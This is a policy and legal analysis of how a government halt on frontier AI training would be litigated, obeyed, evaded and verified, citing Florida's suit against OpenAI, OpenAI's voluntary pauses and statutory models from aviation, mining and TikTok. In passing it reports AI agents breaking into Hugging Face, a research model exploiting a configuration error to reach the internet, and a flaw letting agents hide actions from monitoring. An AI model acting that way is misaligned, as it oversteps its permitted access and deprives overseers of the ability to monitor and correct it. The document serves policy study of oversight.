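If E obeys a TRO issued on Monday evening, refusing gains it three days of training, or 5 per cent of the halt. If it holds out for as long as the miners did after their TRO, it gains about 22 days, or 37 per cent. The government does worst if a judge reads the DPA on Sunday, decides that it probably doesn't cover training, and refuses to order anything.

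### Florida v. OpenAI

In September 2026 Florida asked a court to impose a halt on an AI developer, although no executive order had required one. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June in the state court for Highlands County. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General, 2026) relied on state law, including Florida's consumer-protection statute, and mostly concerned the safety of ChatGPT, especially for children.

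OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court on 2 July because one claim drew on a federal law about children's privacy. On 10 July Florida asked for the case to be sent back and accused the company of wanting only "delay" (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court*, 2026). By 10 September the federal court had returned it to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The dispute over which court should hear the case took about ten weeks, longer than the whole of the example order.

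On Monday 28 September, Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary injunction. The injunction would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and outside approval (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). Uthmeier cited that summer's incidents, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, and Altman's own calls for the industry to slow down. He also claimed that the defendants had publicly endorsed the injunction (Engadget, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*).

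Florida argues that it faces an easier test than a private company would because the consumer statute expressly provides for injunctions. The state says it must show only that it is likely to win, not prove irreparable harm, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). Even if that is right, a judge would have to accept that a law against deceptive and unfair trade practices can govern how a company trains a model it hasn't sold to anyone.

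OpenAI had meanwhile made the case somewhat less urgent. It told reporters that it had paused training of its most capable models the previous Friday and would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. A judge could reasonably ask what an emergency order would add. Florida's best answer is that OpenAI can end a voluntary pause at any time.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that court records showed it still pending when four nonprofit groups filed a similar case on 12 November. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists no event after the motion. By 12 November, 164 days had passed since the complaint and 45 days since the request for an injunction. Those 45 days are three-quarters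 of the example order's length.

The route need not take 164 days. Florida waited 119 days before it asked for urgent relief, and much of its case against new models rests on events after June. The same county court can move quickly. At 11:36 p.m. on Friday 16 October, the Republican Party of Florida asked it to ban political advertisements about a secret grand jury report. The first judge withdrew from the case, and just after noon on Tuesday a second judge refused to act without hearing the other side, as WLRN's *Appeals court denied Hope Florida publication ban, opens second leak probe* (2026) reports. The party had a decision in under four days, but the judge only told it to notify the defendants and arrange a hearing.

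Florida's main disadvantage is that it has no halt until it wins one in court, so OpenAI can keep training while the case is argued. The example order, by contrast, binds E during the litigation. A federal suit under the DPA would avoid most of this problem, because it would begin in federal court and ask the judge to enforce a duty that officials had already imposed.

Other plaintiffs are trying the slower route. The nonprofits are asking a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Eight states sued OpenAI in October, partly to stop it from developing self-improving models that it cannot show to be aligned with human values. California sued on 16 November, asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices (Associated Press, *California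 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

If any of these judges ordered a halt, the developer would have to obey the court order immediately, even while appealing it. Courts applied the same rule when they jailed the Birmingham marchers.

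## Whether firms would comply while they sue

Officials would have to seek a court order against E only if E refused to stop. Large American companies usually obey federal orders while they contest them, and Anthropic obeyed the June export letter within hours without suing. But some ways of obeying would leave a good deal of computing running over the first weekend.

### Four responses

A developer can obey and sue, ending every training run the order covers and asking a judge to suspend the order. It can obey and negotiate, ending the same runs but offering officials something in exchange for lifting the order instead of going to court. It can obey only the letter of the order, stopping what is plainly forbidden and continuing anything doubtful. Or it can refuse, and continue a run that the order plainly covers.

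Unlike a firm that refuses, a firm that obeys the letter of the order can point to a plausible reading that allows what it is doing. If C ends its main run at 7 p.m. on Friday but uses the same chips to produce practice problems for its next model, it is obeying the letter. If E keeps its main run going because its lawyers think the DPA doesn't cover training at all, it is refusing, even if a court later agrees with the lawyers.

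Firms can switch between responses. B might stop on Friday, negotiate for ten days, and sue when the talks fail. A firm that refuses to comply while it sues risks being denied an injunction, because a judge can deny one to a plaintiff who has behaved improperly in the same dispute. E would also struggle to claim idle chips as its injury while they were still running.

### The case for expecting obedience

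Rozenshtein and Bullock predict that a company would obey under protest. Their premises are reasonable, but there is a decent objection to each.

One reason to expect firms to comply is that a pause is reversible. Engineers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, called checkpoints, because parts often fail when a run uses thousands of chips. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days and still finished, so one more stop on a Friday evening would be routine. A checkpoint preserves the model but does not recover lost time. A firm that stops for a weekend loses very little, but one that has been idle for five weeks may have missed a product launch. Reversibility is therefore a stronger reason to expect compliance at the start of a pause than after several weeks.

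Defiance also exposes people and companies other than the developer. The DPA's criminal penalty applies to any person who wilfully breaks an order, which could include the executive who decides to continue and perhaps the engineer who keeps the job running. A cloud provider that hosts the run has its own contracts and licences to protect. These risks may not deter every developer, because the DPA's penalties are light, an order's unlawfulness is a complete defence, and a developer with its own data centre doesn't depend on a cloud provider. An executive whose lawyers were confident that the order was unlawful might continue, but lawyers disagree about whether the DPA covers training, so few could honestly be that confident within hours of the order.

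The last premise is that the government's goodwill is worth more to developers than a few days of training. They want federal contracts, export licences and permits for data centres, and they already work to stay in favour. In August 2026 OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay its Astra model, according to an official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The premise may fail for a firm that has no goodwill left to protect, or that doubts obedience will earn any. Anthropic was in that position in June, in the middle of two lawsuits against the Pentagon, and it still obeyed. Anthropic is only one firm, but its case is the hardest for the premise so far.

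### What a day of waiting costs

At the $2 per chip per hour assumed for E, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. That rate is realistic for long contracts on Nvidia's older H100 chips at the start of 2026, which SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* put at $1.50 to $2.05. A developer training its largest model would probably use newer chips, which now cost several times as much to rent. The table compares SemiAnalysis' combined figure for short and long rentals with the list prices in Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* and the late November market prices in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

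| Nvidia chip | Price per hour | 100,000 chips for a day | For 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.82 | $6.8 million | $406 million |
| H100 (Nebius) | $4.50 | $10.8 million | $648 million |
| B200 (Nebius) | $8.50 | $20.4 million | $1.2 billion |
| B200 (EconoTimes) | $9.52 | $22.8 million | $1.4 billion |
| B300 (EconoTimes) | $10.85 | $26.0 million | $1.6 billion |

Nobody renting 100,000 chips for months pays the list price, so the lower rows probably overstate what a developer spends. Still, at $9.52 per chip per hour, waiting three days for a ruling on a TRO would cost $69 million, and waiting 21 days for a preliminary injunction would cost $480 million. Even waiting the full 60 days would cost about 0.15 per cent of the value of a company worth $900 billion, as Anthropic was in June.

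These sums also assume that the chips sit idle, but the shortage that makes idle chips look so expensive would make it easy for a developer to use them to serve customers instead. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) quotes Nvidia's interim chief executive as saying that customers renewing rentals of its older Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, have agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A developer would not recover everything, because converting a cluster takes time and a firm hoping for a TRO within days wouldn't want to commit its chips to other work. But the loss on hardware could be a small fraction of the figures in the table.

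Losing ground to rivals is probably the greater harm to a firm that complies, and nobody can estimate it well. An order that stops all five developers at once limits the ground a firm can lose to domestic rivals. When OpenAI slowed its work in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that it and Anthropic might end up on different release timelines just as both were preparing to go public. Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause in February, arguing that a developer that stopped alone could make things less safe if others carried on. A halt order removes much of that worry, and a chief executive who privately wanted to slow down might welcome it, but only while the other four firms were also bound and had really stopped.

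The order does not bind laboratories in China. President Trump said in September that the United States was "leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A 60-day halt could use up a quarter of an eight-month lead, or half of a four-month one. The real loss would depend on how fast the Chinese firms were moving. American limits on computing power could delay Z.AI's next model from November into 2027, according to EconoTimes, and could stretch Moonshot AI's gap between releases from six months to a year or more.

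Refusal is still unattractive at the start. Few boards would risk prosecution for the three days of training that E would gain by holding out until a TRO on Monday evening. Refusal is more tempting if E expects judges to deny the government's request, but in that case E could probably win its own suit without breaking the order first.

### The law firms Trump targeted in 2025

In spring 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against law firms that had represented or employed people he regarded as opponents. The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances, ended federal contracts and barred staff from federal buildings, as AP (2026) summarised them. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that all four won in the district court. At least nine other firms settled. They promised free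 legal work that the White House valued at nearly $1 billion in total, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*.

Of the five firms that received an order, four sued and one, Paul Weiss, settled. The other eight firms that settled did so to avoid an order, so the totals make settling look more common than it was among firms that had received one.

The firms that sued and the firm that settled all acted quickly. Perkins Coie had a temporary restraining order six days after the order against it, and WilmerHale had one the day after its own. Paul Weiss announced its deal within a week. Its chairman told colleagues that the firm might not survive a long fight, because clients would think it was out of favour with the administration even if it won in court. That supports the premise about goodwill, since a judge who suspends an order cannot restore a firm's good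 relations with officials.

It is less clear whether settling benefited the firms that did so. In a hostile commentary, *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, Masnick (2026) mentions the legal journalist David Lat's view that these firms had not done too badly, but argues that the deals were by then causing new fights with the President. Prominent lawyers also left several of the firms. In March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop its appeal against the firms that had sued and won, then withdrew that request in less than a day, WHIO reports. Those firms then defended their victories in briefs that cited Paul Weiss's deal, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026) describes. The appeals court in Washington heard the case in May but did not say when it would rule.

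The comparison with a training halt is useful only for the choice between suing and negotiating, because the orders mostly told federal agencies how to treat the law firms and gave the firms little to obey or disobey. Several firms said the orders would effectively bankrupt them, which a 60-day halt would not do to a large AI company. The firms also had strong free-speech claims, whereas a developer would mostly be arguing about the reach of a statute. A developer therefore has more reason to negotiate first than the law firms did, since it has less to fear and a less certain case.

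### TikTok's suppliers in January 2025

The law that Congress passed against TikTok in April 2024 took effect on 19 January 2025. From then on, app stores that distributed TikTok and companies that hosted it risked fines of up to $5,000 for each American user, or as much as $850 billion for about 170 million users. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January. Late on 18 January, TikTok shut itself down in the United States, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores.

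On Sunday 19 January, the day before he took office, Donald Trump posted that he would delay the ban and that companies which kept TikTok running would face no liability. He did not yet have the legal power to promise that. Oracle and Akamai, which hosted TikTok and delivered its videos, accepted the risk anyway, and the app was working again by about midday. Apple and Google were subject to the same law and had the same promise from Trump, but they kept TikTok out of their stores for another 25 days. They restored it on 13 February, after the Attorney General had assured them in writing that they would not be punished.

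A cloud provider hosting a developer's run would be in much the same position as these suppliers. But TikTok's suppliers had almost nine months' notice and stopped after the courts had rejected TikTok's challenge, so their conduct can't show whether firms obey while a case is undecided. Importers did pay the emergency tariffs while they sued, though customs would not have released their goods otherwise. More importantly, the incoming President wanted TikTok to stay online. A president who had just ordered a halt would want suppliers to enforce it, so cloud companies would more likely be cautious, like Apple and Google, than bold, like Oracle. But if the government sent mixed signals, such as an official hinting on television that nobody would be prosecuted, some runs could restart by the next afternoon.

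### What OpenAI stopped and what it left running

OpenAI has halted some of its training twice in 2026 without being ordered to, which is good evidence that a large developer can do so. Both pauses mainly concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts.

The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately paused inference (running models to get answers) in its research clusters wherever the model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives these details and says the security work behind the restart came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". The largest planned RL run stayed on hold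 until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and a few small experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and kept its products available to customers. A developer obeying the example order would probably look similar from the outside, with its biggest run stopped and most of its staff still at work.

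The second pause, which was broader and shorter than the first, came in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three days earlier, Florida had asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models.

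Stopping seems to be easier than restarting. Under the monitoring rules it described in August, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, so it must have a way to do that quickly at any hour. Restarting took longer because OpenAI wanted new safeguards first. A court that suspended a halt order would not require new safeguards before work resumed.

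The two pauses are weaker evidence about willingness, because OpenAI chose when to pause, which runs to pause and when to resume. The broad pauses also lasted 25 days in total, well under half the length of the example order. They do suggest that a leading developer can lose two weeks on its newest models without serious harm, which would make it harder for OpenAI to argue later that a 14-day wait would cause irreparable harm.

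### What "training" leaves out

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's September announcement as covering training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)". The phrase "with tool-use" could limit only inference, or all three. If it limits all three, the company could have continued pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text and uses no tools. OpenAI's later statement mentioned resuming RL and inference but not pre-training. The company may well have stopped everything. But if its description of its own pause leaves this unclear, officials drafting an order in a hurry could easily leave gaps too.

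A firm that wanted to obey only the letter of the example order could try several arguments. Its lawyers could claim that "training runs" means only pre-training and excludes post-training, which covers everything afterwards, including RL. That argument is weak, since post-training also changes the model's weights. Arguments about which compute counts towards the limit are stronger. Much of the compute in RL is used to generate attempts, which is technically inference. If that share were four-fifths, and only the calculations that adjust the weights counted, C could conduct a run five times as large as the order seems to allow.

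The limit's effect also depends on when the count of compute starts. If the limit applies only to compute used after 6 p.m. on Friday, C could resume a nearly finished run and complete it within the limit. If it applies to a whole run from the beginning, C could load the checkpoint and call what follows a new run. C could also split one large run into several smaller ones, or have its existing model write training data for the next model. Writing data isn't training, but doing it during the 60 days would let C move faster on day 61.

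Evaluation might be the most serious gap in an order that stops only training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and such an order would not have stopped that test. If officials feared what a finished model might do inside the company, they would have to cover inference and evaluation explicitly, as OpenAI did in its own pauses.

The law gives some protection to a firm that reads an unclear order in its own favour. Courts tend to resolve real doubt about what a criminal prohibition covers in the defendant's favour, and prosecutors would have to show that C broke the order wilfully. A judge asked to enforce the order would also have to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, rather than just tell C to comply. Officials could close most gaps in the order by amending it a day or two later, once they noticed them. Until then, following only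 the order's literal wording is easy for a firm and much less risky than refusing to comply, so it seems the most likely way for training to continue after Friday evening.

### Who could check that training has stopped

For the first few days, officials would mostly have to rely on what the developers told them. They could demand a signed statement that the covered runs had ended. Lying in it would be a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a heavier penalty than the DPA sets for continuing to train. Title VII of the DPA also lets the government inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony. But an inspector would need access to the systems that assign work to the chips and enough expertise to understand them. Few federal officials have that expertise, and an uncooperative company could make them go to court for access.

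Evidence from outside the company can't easily show whether training has stopped. A utility can report how much electricity a data centre draws, but that amount would hardly fall if the developer had moved its chips from training to serving customers. A cloud provider knows which customer is using which machines, and perhaps the pattern of traffic between them, but usually not what the customer is computing.

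The September pause shows how little the public can see. OpenAI announced it on Friday 25 September, but the company says it had begun about five days earlier. On 23 October the company disclosed that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If that was the first public word of the restart, outsiders had wrongly believed for 22 days that training was still paused. OpenAI had not promised to report the restart at once, and it may have told officials earlier. An order could require each developer to report any restart within an hour, but a firm that was secretly violating the order would ignore that requirement too.

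Independent evaluators could do better if a developer gave them access. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Checking that a large run has ended is simpler than finding security flaws, but evaluators new to a company would probably still need days or weeks to learn where all its training takes place.

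Lawsuits would give officials some of the evidence they lacked. In its sworn statements about its losses, A would have to say which run it had stopped and when. Government lawyers could question the people who signed the statements, and lying in them would be perjury. If B stopped quietly and asked for talks instead, officials would have no sworn statements from it unless they thought to demand them.

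## Statutes that settle in advance when an emergency order binds

Lawyers would spend much of the first week after the example order arguing over points that Congress could have settled beforehand. Congress can specify by statute who may order a stop, what that official must find first, whether the order binds during review, which court reviews it, and how soon that court must rule. It has done most of this for aircraft, mines and railways, though the rules differ widely. In 2024 it also set a statutory timetable for TikTok.

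### Aircraft

Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* section, 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an order at once, "with or without notice", if he believes that an aviation safety emergency requires immediate action. He must then immediately begin a formal proceeding about the emergency.

The FAA used this power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed and killed all 157 people on board, and less than five months after a similar crash in Indonesia. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cited new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking that the two crashes might share a cause. The order let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing, and airlines could get permits to fly empty planes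 to storage or for testing. A halt order could similarly let a developer save a checkpoint and test it. The three American airlines that flew the plane said they would comply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA orders 737 Max planes grounded* (2019).

Airlines had 60 days to challenge the FAA's order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review* section, 49 U.S.C. 46110, sends such challenges to the D.C. Circuit or the appeals court for the challenger's home circuit. The court can suspend an order for good cause, but only after giving the FAA reasonable notice, and it must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. These rules prevent the court from issuing a temporary restraining order without the FAA's knowledge, but they set no deadline for the court to rule. The FAA's *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (2020) ended the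 grounding on 18 November 2020, after 616 days, though airlines still had to fix each plane and retrain pilots before resuming flights.

Congress set a tighter timetable for orders that suspend or revoke a certificate, such as a pilot's licence. Under *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (2020), 49 U.S.C. 44709, an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) normally suspends the order. If the FAA declares an emergency, the order binds immediately, but the holder has 48 hours to ask the board to decide whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the order is suspended during the appeal. The board must decide the appeal within 60 days of its filing. Before Congress added the five-day review in 2000, an emergency order stayed in force until the board's final decision.

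### Mines and railways

Mining law is much harder on the business. Under 30 U.S.C. 817, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to remove almost everyone from the affected area. The inspector has to describe the danger in detail and sign the order. The operator then has 30 days to contest it before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent agency that must offer a hearing and expedite the case. Until the case ends, "the Commission and the courts may not grant temporary relief".

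A final decision can take a long time. In *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company*, an inspector had ordered a withdrawal because drivers of diesel scoops could not see well enough. The case has a 1990 docket number, and the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC) ruled on 31 October 1991.

Congress's ban on temporary relief makes sense for an imminent danger, such as a mine roof about to fall. The fear behind a training halt is closer to the conditions covered by another part of section 817, which are not yet an imminent danger but might become one if mining continues, and which existing technology cannot fix. For those conditions, the inspector can only issue a notice, and the government must investigate and offer a public hearing before it orders anyone out. The mining example therefore gives little support to people who want AI halts to bind without early relief.

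In railway law, a slow review can work against the government. Under 49 U.S.C. 20104 (*Emergency authority*), a contested emergency order lapses after 30 days if the review is unfinished, unless the Transportation Secretary decides in writing that the emergency continues.

Suppose Congress copied each of these rules into a law on AI training, and developer A contested the example order over the first weekend.

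| Rule | When A could first train again |
|---|---|
| Current law | Within days if it wins a TRO, or around day 21 with a typical injunction |
| FAA emergency order | Whenever an appeals court suspends the order, after notice to the government |
| FAA certificate order | By day 7, if the board finds no emergency |
| Mine withdrawal order | After a final decision, perhaps later than day 60 |
| Railway emergency order | By day 30, unless the Secretary renews the finding |

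### The TikTok law

Congress passed the TikTok law because it feared that China could use the app to collect Americans' data and influence what they watched. President Biden signed it on 24 April 2024. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, had 270 days to sell the American business. If it did not, app stores and hosting companies could no longer lawfully support the app. Anyone challenging the law had to sue in the D.C. Circuit within 165 days, according to the text in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024).

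TikTok sued in May 2024. In the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the two sides gave sworn evidence directly to the appeals judges, who found no dispute over essential facts. The court heard argument on 16 September and upheld the law on 6 December. TikTok applied to the Supreme Court on 16 December, and the justices agreed to hear the case two days later, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. They heard argument on 10 January 2025 and upheld the law unanimously on 17 January, two days before the ban was due to begin.

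The TikTok dispute ended 268 days after the President signed the law, including 32 days at the Supreme Court. That is fast for a major constitutional case, but the courts had nine months before the law's deadline, and TikTok could operate until then. A developer under a 60-day halt would be unable to train while it waited for a ruling.

Courts blocked the government's 2020 restrictions on TikTok for going beyond IEEPA, as the Supreme Court recounted in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). The statute also removed that argument. Because Congress had named TikTok in it, the company could argue only that the law was unconstitutional. A halt statute that expressly covered training would likewise deprive developers of their best argument against an order under the DPA.

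Even so, the government did not enforce the law it had defended. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the instruction four times. The law allows one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the President certifies to Congress that a sale is well advanced, with binding agreements in place. Even a valid extension would have run out by 19 April 2025. On 22 January 2026, 368 days after the ban was supposed to start, the buyers announced that they were acquiring TikTok's American business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok’s US Entity*.

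Two investors in TikTok's competitors sued in March 2026. In the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they and a former TikTok employee claim that the extensions were illegal and that the sale leaves ByteDance too closely involved. The government replied that the investors had sued too late and had no standing, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026). The statute allows 90 days to challenge an action taken under it. If that period began with the President's order of 25 September 2025 approving the plan for the sale, it ended on 24 December. A short filing deadline makes a developer sue quickly, but it can also prevent lawsuits by people who want the law enforced.

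A quick judgment can settle whether the government may act, but the TikTok case shows that it doesn't make the government act. Courts rarely order officials to enforce a law, even one that says the Attorney General "shall" do so. If the President no longer wanted a halt after making a deal with E, A to D would have no easy way to make him enforce it. Congress could give someone else a right to sue. The railway statute, for example, lets an employee who faces imminent injury sue the Transportation Secretary for unreasonably failing to issue an emergency order.

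### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to restrict AI models, which Congress has not given any American agency. Under Article 93 the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

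Article 93 is a poor tool for stopping training, because the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission could perhaps use it to require something like the June shutdown of Fable 5, but not to issue the example order.

Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, challenging an EU measure in court does not suspend it, though the court can suspend it if circumstances require. An AI provider would go to the General Court in Luxembourg and could not choose among courts as American developers can. The court's president can grant interim relief if the provider shows a plausible case and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, and if the balance of interests favours relief.

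The president can suspend a measure provisionally before the Commission has replied, but a full ruling on interim relief often takes months. In November 2023 ByteDance asked the president to suspend a decision that placed it under the EU's rules for the largest digital platforms, and the president refused nearly three months later, in February 2024. At that pace, a 60-day restriction would expire before the full ruling unless the president suspended it provisionally. A suspension can also be reversed. In September 2023 the president suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that order six months later.

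### American bills and state laws

None of the best-known American AI bills and laws of 2025 and 2026 appears to let an official stop a training run. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and relies on civil penalties for enforcement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works similarly. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits that ban.

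The closest bill in Congress is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Developers could not deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations unless they took part in a testing programme run by the Energy Department. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The ban would cover deployment, not training. The bill sets no timetable for court review, so a developer would presumably have to challenge the ban through an ordinary lawsuit.

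### The case for a halt statute and the case against

Speed is one reason to pass such a statute. The example order already binds on delivery, so the statute would save time in the court challenge that follows. A judge asked for a temporary restraining order on Saturday would no longer have to decide whether a Korean War law about production covers AI training.

A statute could also set standards for emergency orders, such as requiring written findings. The June letter to Anthropic gave no reasons, whereas the FAA had to include its findings in the order that grounded the 737 MAX. With written findings, a developer can respond to the reasons for an order and see what it would have to fix, and a judge can test whether those reasons hold up.

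The legitimacy argument has support inside the industry. Days before the June letter, Amodei wrote in an essay that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein, who reports the essay, argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to set meaningful standards and a defined process. But Amodei was writing about deployment, and a developer could support a power to block deployment while opposing a power to halt training.

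Favouritism is also the most serious objection. An order against one firm gives its rivals a lead, and Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. With a power modelled on the mining law, the same officials could have stopped the company's training, and no judge could have suspended the order. Congress could make it harder to single out a critic by requiring every order to cover all models above the same compute limit, but such an order would also stop training at firms whose models nobody was worried about.

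Another safeguard would be an independent board like the NTSB to check whether the emergency was real. But President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chair in May 2025, and the Supreme Court has let him keep dismissed members of other independent agencies out of office while they sue. A new AI board might therefore be less independent than its designers intended.

An order to halt training can also be an honest mistake, and a ban on interim relief would still bind the developer to it. Such a ban changes the outcome only when a judge who had seen the evidence would have suspended the order. If wrongly suspending a necessary halt is 100 times as harmful as wrongly keeping an unnecessary one, the ban is worthwhile when more than about 1 per cent (1/101) of the orders that judges would suspend are necessary. That threshold is low if catastrophe is a real possibility. But the calculation assumes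 that the ban does not affect which orders are issued, and officials who knew that no judge could intervene for 60 days would probably issue more bad ones.

The rule for aviation certificates looks like a better compromise. Under it, the halt would bind for up to a week, or about 12 per cent of its 60 days, whatever the developers did. It would continue after that only if someone outside the agency agreed that the emergency was real. The main difficulty is that no body comparable to the NTSB, which has investigated crashes since 1967, has the expertise to judge an unfinished AI model in five days.
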